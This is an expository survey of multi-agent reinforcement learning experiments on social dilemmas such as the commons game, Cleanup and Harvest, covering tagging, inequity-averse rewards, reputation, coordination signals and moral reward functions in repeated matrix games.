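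The owner leaves the last apple unpicked because it no longer has to share the regrowth with eleven others. But it acquired its territory with a weapon that no other agent had. The experiment shows that exclusion can lead to conservation, but it doesn't show how agents with equal abilities would divide the field.

In the next experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the maps differed in how easy it was to defend a region. Some had walled regions with a single entrance, one had extra entrances, and one had no interior walls. Returns were most unequal where agents could most easily keep others out. On the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the four regions were equally productive, but never did if one region had denser apples, which regrew faster. On the maps without defensible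 regions, the first agents to learn gained no lasting advantage.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for multi-agent learning, includes a version of the commons game with rooms that a single player can defend. According to its description of the game, agents learn to harvest sustainably more easily once they have learned to keep others out. Taking turns could in principle earn the group just as much reward with less inequality, but the developers had never seen agents learn to do this spontaneously.

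### How many agents should tag?

The empirical payoff matrix from Gathering covers only two players. For larger groups, Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Each agent adopts either a policy that tags or one that does not. The horizontal axis shows how many agents do not tag, and three curves show the average returns of taggers, non-taggers and the whole group.

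After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers regardless of how many agents tagged. Tagging was therefore the best choice whatever the others did, and every agent tagged at the Nash equilibrium. The group as a whole earned the most when seven agents did not tag.

The best outcome for the group is a mixture of tagging and not tagging, so the two don't quite correspond to defection and cooperation. The run without beams also suggests this. The diagram does show, however, that self-interest leads to more tagging than is good for the group.

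The effect of one agent's choice on the others also changed during training. After 500 episodes, an agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were not tagging, a further switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. This may be because a new non-tagger stops threatening the taggers' territories and competes for apples in the open areas instead.

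A Schelling diagram, like a payoff matrix, covers only the policies the researchers chose, so it omits the policy of tagging only those who eat the last apple. Researchers still use these diagrams to check that a new game is a social dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) does so for a new orchard game, in which language-model agents exhausted the apples within each trial.

### Comparing the agents with people

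If cooperation means a high total income, as it does for Willis and colleagues, the recovered group cooperates better than the collapsed one. But its behaviour would be more accurately described as rationing by force. The agents learned to tag more often, and the field survived because some of them were always missing from it. The agent with its own territory did spare apples, but it kept the proceeds for itself.

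The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that people who share a resource often preserve it without dividing it into private property or handing it to the government, although many groups fail. Her colleagues compared 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how.

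Long-lasting systems also exclude people, generally by drawing clear boundaries between legitimate users and outsiders. But most users within the boundaries have a say in the rules, and the people who monitor the resource answer to the users. Penalties start very low and increase for repeated violations. Ostrom and her colleagues found no case of harvesters retaliating permanently, as the Grim strategy does. In the commons game, agents have no such rules to break, and the beam removes a careful harvester for the same 25 steps as a greedy one.

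Ostrom's laboratory experiments provide a closer comparison. In one, participants could not talk to each other but could pay a fee to fine another member of their group. The fines helped protect the shared resource, but people used them so much that their net earnings fell. This resembles the excess tagging in the Schelling diagram. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible earnings, even after subtracting the fines.

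In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), people harvested a spatial renewable resource in real time, much as the agents do. Without communication, the participants depleted it quickly and persistently. When they could talk between rounds, they formed informal rules and, according to Perolat and colleagues, often divided the resource into territories. In a similar experiment, *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), half of the participants were willing to invest in changing the rules from open access to private property. Both people and agents can therefore end up with territories, but people can agree on the borders, while the agents in the commons game have to enforce them by hitting intruders.

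### Excluding the right agents for the right time

How long an exclusion lasts and who is excluded both matter. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied groups of four people who depended on a common pool of 200 units. In each round, an automated manager gave every player a share of the pool. Players chose how much to keep and returned the rest, which grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit. The players could not talk or punish one another, so only the manager could exclude anyone.

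Equal shares encouraged free-riding, and only 5% of those games reached round 40 with all four players still active. Under a second rule, the manager gave each player a share in proportion to what they had just returned. A player who returned nothing therefore received nothing, had nothing to return in the next round, and was permanently excluded. At least one player lasted to the end in 60% of these games, but all four never lasted together. As with the defended territories in the commons game, the pool survived but the players fared unequally.

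Koster and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a manager to maximise the players' total earnings. It usually excluded defectors for one to five rounds and then brought them back with a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and more equal when it was full. Players earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule, with less inequality. A simple formula that imitated this policy worked nearly as well, and the players preferred it. The result shows that exclusion can sustain a shared resource without being permanent. However, a central authority handed out the quotas, so the result doesn't show whether people or agents would arrive at short exclusions on their own.

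Agents can use reputation to decide whom to exclude, without a manager. In Wu's version of Harvest, agents lower their opinion of anyone they see eating one of the last two apples in view, and raise it for anyone who stands next to such an apple and leaves it. Firing at an agent in good standing also hurts the shooter's reputation, but firing at one with a bad reputation does not. With this system, the average return rose from about 50 to more than 110, and the group was more peaceful.

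Most of this gain probably comes from the way Wu rewards the agents. At every step, each agent's own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, is added to its reward from apples, so a perfect reputation is worth one apple per step. This rewards restraint directly, so the agents did not have to discover its benefits themselves. Even agents that never exchanged opinions exceeded 110.

When gossip spread every agent's opinions to the whole group, returns and sustainability were highest but equality was lowest. Wu suggests that agents with a bad reputation became targets everywhere and had little chance to repair it. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefits without the loss of equality.

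### Restraint without a beam

Selfish agents can also learn to take turns if they have a common signal to coordinate on. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained groups of up to 64 agents in a model of a fishery. The catch for a given effort is proportional to the stock of fish, so overfishing makes everyone's effort less productive long before the fish run out. Each agent sees its own latest effort and earnings, but not the stock or the other agents.

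Danassis and colleagues added a number that all agents could see and that cycled through a fixed sequence. The number was unrelated to the fish, but the agents learned to time their fishing by it. In one group of four, two agents fished on the first and third values and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the number, all four fished constantly at about 40% effort. With a cycle of three values, two agents took turns fishing on two of the values and both rested on the third, which let the stock recover.

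Across the settings compared, the signal increased total earnings by 258% on average. The average is this high partly because groups without the signal did so badly when they wiped out the fish. Where fish were plentiful, the gain was below 10%. The method worked with PPO, but agents trained with DDPG, another common learning algorithm, never found a sustainable policy, with or without the signal. The agents that the signal helped had no beam and no reward for being considerate. Since a meaningless number would not make them less selfish, at least part of their trouble must have been coordination.

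The commons game also resets the field after every episode, even if the agents have depleted it. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) extends the game to thousands of agents in a world that never resets. These agents receive no rewards. They survive and reproduce if they eat enough, and their offspring inherit slightly altered copies of their neural networks.

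Three of five runs collapsed after several generations. In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed most closely, the population grew until it had eaten nearly all the food, and more cautious foraging then spread. Many agents travelled long distances and ate whatever they found, while others stayed beside a patch and ate sparingly, which kept it growing for themselves and the offspring born next to them. In separate tests, 9 of 50 sampled agents ate less greedily when food was abundant than when it was scarce. When offspring began to appear around them, the agents ate more at first, then slowed down again.

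This is closer to voluntary restraint than anything in the 2017 experiment, though most runs in this world failed. It may also depend on family ties, because offspring appear beside their parents and an agent that spares food often leaves it to its own descendants. Hamon and colleagues leave the question of whether this matters to future work.

Group size is a further obstacle. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could live on scarce wild food or cultivate a more rewarding plant by watering it, spreading its seeds and removing weeds. Small groups learned to farm if they valued the future highly enough. Farming failed in groups of more than about five because some agents ate the crop without doing any of the work. It returned when agents with high rewards could copy themselves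 and agents with very low rewards died, and the population then grew to the simulation's limit of 32. Freeloaders could copy themselves under the same rules as farmers, but groups with many freeloaders had less to eat.

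## Cleanup and Harvest: agents that dislike unequal rewards

An agent benefits from free riding as long as its reward depends only on what it collects. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) changed that reward without changing the dilemma itself. Their agents lose reward when some members of the group do better than others. The idea comes from behavioural economics. In the Dictator game, for example, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%, although they could keep it all.

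### Two games with late consequences

Hughes and colleagues used two games for five agents. In both, each agent sees a 15 × 15 patch of squares around itself and earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma. Apples grow in a field, and a river elsewhere on the map supplies the field with water. At each step, new waste has a 50% chance of appearing in the river. As waste builds up, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Every episode starts with the river just past that point, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the field to do it.

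Harvest is a slower-growing version of the commons game. An empty spot has a 0.5% chance per step of growing an apple if there is one apple within two squares, 2% if there are two, and 5% if there are three or more. If there are none, no apple grows there.

Agents in both games have a beam that fines its target instead of removing it. Each hit reduces the target's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1.

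Both games are what Hughes and colleagues call intertemporal social dilemmas, in which defecting always earns the most reward over a short enough period. An agent that cleans the river gives up apples now, and the apples that grow as a result appear later in another part of the map, where another agent may eat them first. In Harvest, eating the last apple of a patch gives an immediate reward of 1. If the agent spares it, each empty spot nearby takes 200 steps on average to regrow, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward 200 steps away keeps only 13% of its value. Such delays make it hard for a learner to connect an action with its consequences.

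### The inequity-aversion reward

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal payoffs in one-off games. Hughes and colleagues extended it to games that unfold over time. At step $t$, agent $i$ learns from the reward

$$u_i^t=r_i^t-\alpha\,\text{behind}_i^t-\beta\,\text{ahead}_i^t.$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the agent's game reward. The other two terms are the average amounts by which agent $i$ is behind and ahead of the others. With $N$ agents, they are

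$$\text{behind}_i^t=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(0,\,e_j^t-e_i^t),$$
$$\text{ahead}_i^t=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(0,\,e_i^t-e_j^t).$$

$\alpha$ sets the penalty for having less than other agents, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for having more. Economists call these preferences disadvantageous and advantageous inequity aversion, and Hughes and colleagues compare them loosely to envy and guilt.

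The quantities being compared are smoothed rewards:

$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t.$$

This is a running total in which older rewards count for less, at a rate set by the discount factor $\gamma$ and a second number, $\lambda$. Without smoothing, an agent that happened to eat on this step would look better off than the others, even if they had all eaten equally often.

A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 shows the effect of the two penalties. Equal outcomes carry no penalty. A lone defector is 3 ahead, so its payoff falls to $4-3\beta$, which is worse than cooperating if $\beta$ is above 1/3. A lone cooperator is 3 behind, so its payoff falls to $1-3\alpha$. With $\beta$ above 1/3, the $\beta$ penalty removes greed while the $\alpha$ penalty increases fear, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, and mutual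 defection remains one.

### An example with three agents

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play Cleanup and $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9. A and B have been eating apples and each has a smoothed reward of 2, while C has been cleaning and has a smoothed reward of 0. On this step, A eats an apple. The weights are $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$, which gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results.

| | A | B | C |
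|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New smoothed reward | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Average amount ahead of the others | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average amount behind the others | 0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Reward with only the penalty for having more | 0.905 | −0.045 | 0 |
| Reward with only the penalty for having less | 1 | −2.5 | −11.5 |

A's penalty for having more is small on each step, but it continues as long as A stays ahead. The new apple adds 0.05 to the penalty on this step, 0.045 on the next, and so on, for a total of 0.5. A still gains from eating, but only half as much as it would without the penalty. If rewards faded more slowly, with $\gamma\lambda$ above 0.95, an agent ahead of all the others would lose more from an apple than it gained. A can also reduce the penalty by cleaning, because this lets the others eat more.

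Fining A is a quicker way for C to reduce its penalty for having less. If C fines A on this step, C loses 1 and its smoothed reward falls to −1, but A's falls far below that. Only B is still ahead of C, by 2.8, so C's penalty shrinks from 11.5 to 7. Including the loss of 1, C's reward is −8 instead of −11.5. For a selfish agent, fining A would only reduce its reward by 1.

### Contributions in Cleanup, fines in Harvest

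The agents learned independently with A3C, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when its outcome is better than the agent estimated. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in both games.

In Cleanup, agents contributed more when they were penalized for having more reward than others. When all five agents in a group had this penalty, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples. Penalizing agents for having less reward than others did not help. This makes sense because an agent that is ahead can help the others catch up by cleaning, while an agent that is behind can fine others for eating apples, but this does little to make them clean.

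The pattern was reversed in Harvest. The penalty for having more than others helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. The penalty for having less helped much more, and giving it to one of the five agents was enough. That agent fined others that took too much, which gave them an immediate reason to stop. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the penalty for having more is too noisy a signal in Harvest, because who is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly.

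In a further experiment, delaying the penalties removed their benefit in both games. This supports the paper's main explanation that the penalties work as an early warning, because the inequality created by defection is visible at once, before the damage occurs.

The group harvested sustainably but lost a large part of its reward to fines. The penalty for having less can also lead agents to destroy another agent's rewards. In a small test game with two agents, one started with twice as many apples, and the poorer agent could press a button to delete the richer agent's apples. Agents with this penalty pressed the button even though they gained no apples.

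In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven inequity-averse agents in Harvest with PPO. Their average collective return was −1,935, against 211 for selfish agents. Only fines can push the total below zero, so on average the fines exceeded the rewards from the harvest. Results varied greatly between runs, and a few very bad ones may account for much of the average. The map, algorithm and weights also differed from those in the 2018 experiments, but the success of a single policing agent evidently depends on such details.

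A simplified calculation by Hughes and colleagues helps explain why so many agents must have the penalty for having more than others before it works. Suppose that in the short run a defector gets $d$, a cooperator gets a smaller amount $c$, and a share $p$ of the group cooperates. A defector is then ahead of the group average by $(d-c)p$. If it loses $b$ for each unit of that lead, defecting pays less than cooperating only when $p$ is above $1/b$. With $b=2$, more than half the group must already be cooperating for the penalty to deter defection. An agent that fines others does not have to wait for them to cooperate.

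### Equal shares of very little

A group in which everyone gets nothing is perfectly equal. Preferences about how rewards are divided can therefore leave a group poor.

This also happened with social value orientation, a related preference that psychologists use to describe how people weigh their own gains against those of others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) expresses it as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 45° the agent has as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others have everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far its actual angle is from the target. Populations of 30 agents played in groups of five. In Cleanup, populations with every target at 45° had an average collective return of about 1, hardly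 better than the −10 of selfish agents. When every target was 90°, the return was 564, but most agents worked while a few ate. Mixed populations with an average target of 75° had the highest return, 1,939, and shared the rewards far more evenly. In a version of Harvest, uniform 90° populations collected more than the mixed ones (1,553 against 1,168), but again with much greater inequality.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* adds a direct concern for how much the other agent gets. For two agents with positive returns, the quantity to maximise is

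$$u=\left(wR_{\text{self}}^{\rho}+(1-w)R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the agent's own return and $\rho$, which is at most 1, controls the dislike of inequality. With both set to 0.5, returns of 16 and 0 are worth 4, while returns of 8 and 8 are worth 8. With $\rho=1$, both divisions would be worth 8. The formula uses returns from the current step onwards, so cleaning counts in an agent's favour once the apples it makes possible arrive.

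In a two-agent version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, and in two with inequity aversion. The first group's reward per step was 0.31, compared with 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.18 for agents that maximised the average reward. In the other two groups, one agent always did all the cleaning.

The same method did better in a two-agent Harvest (0.72 against 0.43), but this comparison used a single random seed. In both games the agents put a weight of only 0.3 on their own return, so they mostly worked for their partner. The tests do not show how they would do with a selfish partner. In a separate test of five-agent Harvest, the strength of the fairness preference made little difference until the preference was extreme.

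### Without access to others' rewards

In Hughes and colleagues' model, each agent can see every other agent's smoothed reward. A simulation can easily supply these values, but rival car manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to share their cars' rewards with one another.

*Fairness over Equality* requires agents to know less about each other's rewards. Each agent learns how well another is doing only when that agent is in view, and it passes on what it last heard about the rest. In the tests, this local information was enough to support cooperation. The method assumes that the reports are true, but an agent that disliked being fined might benefit from understating its reward.

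Mohamed and colleagues remove the reports altogether. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It proceeds as follows:

1. It learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applies this prediction to another agent's experience, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.
3. It uses the estimates in the ordinary inequity-aversion formula.
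4. In one version, it also adds its estimate of the future reward available from the other agent's position. This look-ahead keeps an agent that is cleaning from appearing worse off than it is, since apples will soon grow for it.

They call these self-referenced preferences. In Cleanup with five agents and a view of the whole map, the results over eight runs were:

| Agents | Collective return | Return of the poorest agent |
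|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, own estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Rewarded for others' gains, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

The third group shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. The fourth group collected the most apples, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning.

The second and third groups differ in the look-ahead as well as in the source of the rewards, so comparing them doesn't show that agents do better when they cannot see each other's rewards. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled the output of the self-referenced agents. Without it, they would have collected less than the agents that saw the true rewards. With seven agents, however, the self-referenced group collected 1,069 even without the look-ahead, compared with 345 for the group with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues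 have not isolated the reason, but they report that agents with true rewards stopped eating when the penalty for having more than others was strong, as the arithmetic of the three-agent example would suggest.

The look-ahead failed when agents saw only a 15 × 15 window, the size used in 2018. Self-referenced inequity-averse agents then earned nothing in Cleanup, and adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation. An agent has to estimate the value of another's position from a view of a different part of the map, and errors in that estimate look like inequality. A simpler preference, for others to do well, still worked with the narrow view. Mohamed and colleagues used it to adjust how strongly each action was reinforced, rather than adding it to the reward, and the group collected about 1,280.

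In Harvest, agents with self-referenced inequity aversion and the look-ahead scored 271, compared with 211 for selfish agents. But a control group whose extra reward depended only on each agent's own apples scored 302, so the small gain is weak evidence that a concern for fairness helped.

### Equal rewards for unequal agents

If one agent earns more than another for the same behaviour, a penalty for inequality can punish cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The first prisoner faces 0 years for betraying a silent partner, 1 if both stay silent, 2 if both betray, and 3 for staying silent alone. The second faces 5, 6, 7 and 8 years in the same four cases. If the second betrays the first, the second gets 5 years and the first gets 3, so directly comparing their sentences makes the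 betrayer look like the victim.

Any such difference in payoffs makes a dilemma asymmetric. The paper's main correction is to rescale each agent's smoothed reward by its own lowest and highest values so far:

$$\text{rescaled reward}=\frac{\text{current value}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}.$$

Applying the same rescaling to the prison sentences gives each prisoner 1 for betraying a silent partner, 0.67 for mutual silence, 0.33 for mutual betrayal and 0 for being betrayed, so mutual cooperation no longer looks unfair. The second correction weights the social penalty more heavily for agents with more influence over the environment.

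One test used a Harvest game with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. The beam removed agents from play instead of fining them. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took all the remaining apples. With a target angle of 45°, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners, since removing them narrowed the gap. With the corrections, both types harvested and the targeted attacks stopped.

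Another test used Coins, a game in which two agents collect coins of two colours and each loses reward when the other takes a coin of its colour. One agent received three times as much reward per coin as the other. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but with the corrections both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and learned faster.

With rescaling, an agent that has never earned much has a low maximum, so a small reward counts as a good outcome for it. This makes sense if the agent earns little because of a fixed difference in ability, but not if other agents have kept it away from the apples. The designer also has to know which agents have the advantage before setting the extra weights.

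Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder case, in which two of five agents in Cleanup valued apples at 2 instead of 1. The self-referenced agents shared rewards more evenly than the agents that saw the true rewards. However, in every group the high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others, so their return was roughly twice as high. Even the agents that saw the true values did not compensate for the difference.

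### Guilt about harm

The penalty for having more than others applies even if an agent did nothing to cause the inequality. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, use a narrower penalty that applies when an agent exposes a partner to a risk that turns out badly. They also try to set its size from human data, whereas Hughes and colleagues chose theirs by trying different values.

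The data come from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had. The estimate was 1.118. They then trained two agents that took turns choosing for both. If the chooser picked the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payoff, the chooser lost $w$ times the difference.

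| Weight $w$ | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People in the experiment | 48% |

The match with people is close, but it is poor evidence for the calibration. The guilt estimate had a standard error of 7.39, more than six times the estimate itself, so the data are compatible with no guilt effect (p = 0.44). The estimate was also measured in happiness points per bad result, but the experiment used it as a multiplier on lost payoff. Each weight had only one training run. The experiment does show that a penalty for causing harm can make agents more careful with a partner's payoff. But the agents played a lottery, so it is still unclear whether such a penalty would lead agents to clean the river in Cleanup.

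### Exploitation by selfish partners

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents penalized for having more than others are "quite exploitable". Such an agent keeps contributing while a selfish one eats, so nearly the whole group needs the penalty.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reward an agent loses through this kind of consideration in two-player games. The agent estimates its partner's return by swapping their roles, then adds that estimate to its own. In an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, it ended up with 0.7 per round against a selfish PPO learner, which got 3.7.

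Their remedy is a second policy that tries to lower the partner's return. The agent switches to it for a fixed number of steps when the partner's actions have reduced the agent's own return too far below what it would expect with a cooperator. Against this agent, the selfish learner came to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 per round. The inequity-aversion formula contains a weaker defence of the same sort. Its penalty for having less makes it worse to keep cooperating with a defector, but it gives the agent no plan for getting the defector to cooperate again.

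Retaliation was less useful in a small two-agent version of Cleanup. A selfish learner got a combined reward of 18 with a partner that always cooperated, 16 with one that retaliated, and 14 with another selfish learner, though the ranges overlapped. The selfish learner cleaned more when its partner retaliated, but the partner did so mainly by zapping the learner out of action for five rounds, during which the learner could not clean.

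## Moral theories as reward functions in repeated two-player games

An inequity-averse agent still gets rewarded for collecting apples, because its reward is the game reward minus a penalty for inequality. In their 2023 paper on repeated games, Tennant and colleagues instead trained moral agents only on a moral reward, a number meant to represent a theory such as utilitarianism. The points an agent scores in the game affect its moral reward only if the formula for that reward includes them.

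With two players and two actions, these rewards are simple enough to analyse by hand, and the analysis predicts most of what the agents learned. It also suggests that some of the results, including several about selfish agents, arose because the agents had not finished learning.

### Five moral rewards

Let $r^M_t$ be the moral agent's game reward in round $t$ and $r^O_t$ its partner's. Let $a^M_t$ and $a^O_t$ be their actions, each either C (cooperate) or D (defect). The moral reward is $m_t$.

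Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare. The utilitarian agent therefore receives the sum of both game rewards:

$$m_t=r^M_t+r^O_t.$$

The deontological agent follows a norm of conditional cooperation, which forbids defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. It pays a penalty $\xi$ whenever it breaks the norm:

$$m_t=\begin{cases}-\xi & \text{if } a^M_t=D \text{ and } a^O_{t-1}=C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

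Virtue ethics judges people by their character, and the paper models two virtues separately. The equality agent receives

$$m_t=1-\frac{|r^M_t-r^O_t|}{r^M_t+r^O_t},$$

which is 1 when both players earn the same and falls towards 0 as one of them takes a larger share. The kindness agent receives $\xi$ for cooperating, whoever the partner is and whatever the partner does:

$$m_t=\begin{cases}\xi & \text{if } a^M_t=C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

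A virtuous person presumably has more than one virtue, so a fifth agent combines the two:

$$m_t=\beta E_t+(1-\beta)K_t.$$

Here $E_t$ is the equality reward, and $K_t$ is the kindness reward rescaled to 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Tennant and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\xi$ to 5, which is about the largest payoff in any of their games. Researchers have since used the utilitarian and deontological rewards to train language models.

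### The Prisoner's Dilemma under each reward

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the paper has R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. Replacing these payoffs with moral rewards gives each agent a different game:

| Own action, partner's action | Game reward | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
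| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian agent does better by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the total rises by 1. Even when the partner defects every time, the pair earns 5 a round instead of 4. The kindness agent also does better by cooperating in every case.

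The equality agent earns the most reward by matching its partner's action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equal outcomes worth 1, so its reward doesn't favor the one in which both players earn more in the game. Inequity aversion avoids this problem because it keeps the game reward, so mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 2.

The mixed agent's two rewards conflict only when its partner defects, because defecting then earns more equality reward and cooperating earns more kindness reward. With weight $\beta$ on equality, cooperating with a defector is worth $0.4\beta+(1-\beta)$ and defecting is worth $\beta$, so cooperating is worth more when $\beta$ is below 0.625. At $\beta = 0.5$, the mixed agent should behave like the kindness agent.

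The deontological reward needs its own table, because it depends on what the partner did in the previous round:

| | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | 0 |
| Defect now | −5 | 0 |

The agent should cooperate after its partner cooperates. After the partner defects, the norm permits either action, and the agent receives the same reward for either one.

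### Who cooperated with whom

Tennant and colleagues paired six types of agent, five moral and one selfish, in every combination, including each type with itself. Every pairing had 100 runs, each consisting of 10,000 rounds of one game. Both players were Q-learners with the same one-round memory, discount factor and falling exploration rate as the selfish pairs described earlier. Their learning rate was 0.01, and their estimates started at 0. The percentages below are the share of the 100 runs with a given outcome in the final round.

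In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with one another in every run. The selfish agent always defected and exploited all four. Two selfish agents defected against each other, as did a selfish agent and an equality agent. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other half the time.

Against the selfish agent, four of the five moral types earned a payoff of 1 a round when they could have earned 2 by defecting, so acting morally lost them 1 a round. This is hardly a failure by utilitarian standards, because the utilitarian agent's loss of 1 gives its partner 2 more. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected that it can justify sacrificing some people for the benefit of others, and here the utilitarian agent sacrifices some of its own payoff for a partner that gives nothing back.

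The mixed agent behaved almost identically to the kindness agent, as the arithmetic predicts. In a separate test with different weights, it began to protect itself from the selfish agent only when $\beta$ was above 0.8, rather than at the calculated threshold of 0.625, possibly because a selfish partner also acts at random early on. Against a random partner, cooperating is the better choice for the mixed agent until $\beta$ reaches 1, so at intermediate weights it has to unlearn cooperation later.

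### A tie in the deontological agent's table

The deontological agent cooperated with a defector in every run against the selfish agent, even though its norm does not require this. The Q-learning update explains why it might cooperate or defect in this situation. The Q-value for defecting after the partner cooperated falls below 0, but all the others start at 0 and stay there. After the partner defects, both actions bring a reward of 0. The agent can also avoid all future penalties by cooperating, so its highest estimate for the next state is 0 too. The update therefore has no error to correct, and the two actions stay tied, so the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

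In the appendix, Tennant and colleagues report that the deontological agent ended in mutual defection in half of its runs against a program that always defects. They explain that its reward allows it to play randomly against a defector, but not why it cooperated every time with the selfish learner, which also ended up always defecting. Cooperating and defecting earn the agent equal reward in both cases, so the cause may be a detail of the code, such as a tie-breaking rule that picks the first action on the list.

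This affects how much we can conclude about deontological ethics from the result. An agent that always broke ties by defecting would obey the norm just as well. It would be playing Tit for Tat, which copies the partner's last action, and the selfish agent could not exploit it for more than one round at a time. But two such agents would stay in mutual defection once they reached it. If both break ties at random, each round of mutual defection has a one in four chance of being followed by mutual cooperation, and the norm then keeps them cooperating.

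### Cooperation and exploitation through slow learning

The equality agent's treatment of its cooperative partners is also puzzling. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it exploited the other moral types in 15–20% of runs, although it earns 0.4 for defecting against a cooperator and would earn 1 for cooperating. Tennant and colleagues found that in the last 20 rounds of its games with the utilitarian agent, it always defected in 9% of runs and switched between cooperating and defecting in another 11%.

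They put this down to unfinished learning and tested the idea by extending training to 50,000 rounds. The equality agent then learned to cooperate fully with utilitarian, deontological and kindness partners. Over the original 10,000 rounds, it had achieved less equality than the other moral types because it learned slowly.

The payoffs help explain why the equality agent learns so slowly. Early in training, its partner acts at random, so cooperating and defecting both earn it 0.7 on average. A utilitarian agent gets 5.5 for cooperating and 4.5 for defecting, so it can start learning to cooperate at once. For the equality agent, cooperating becomes the better choice only as its partner becomes more reliable, and by then it rarely explores. Its exploration rate falls linearly to zero, so three quarters of its random actions come in the first half of training.

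More training should not change how two equality agents treat each other, because mutual defection already gives them the highest possible reward.

The same reasoning applies to the selfish agent in the other two games. These were Chicken, with R = 4, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 1, and the Stag Hunt, with R = 5, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with one another in every run of both. The selfish agent treated them much better than in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

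| Game | Selfish agent cooperated with them | Selfish agent exploited them | Its payoff against a cooperator: cooperate / defect | Its payoff against a random partner: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 100% | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Chicken | over 40% | 56–57% | 4 / 5 | 3 / 3 |
| Stag Hunt | over 55% | up to 43% | 5 / 4 | 3 / 3 |

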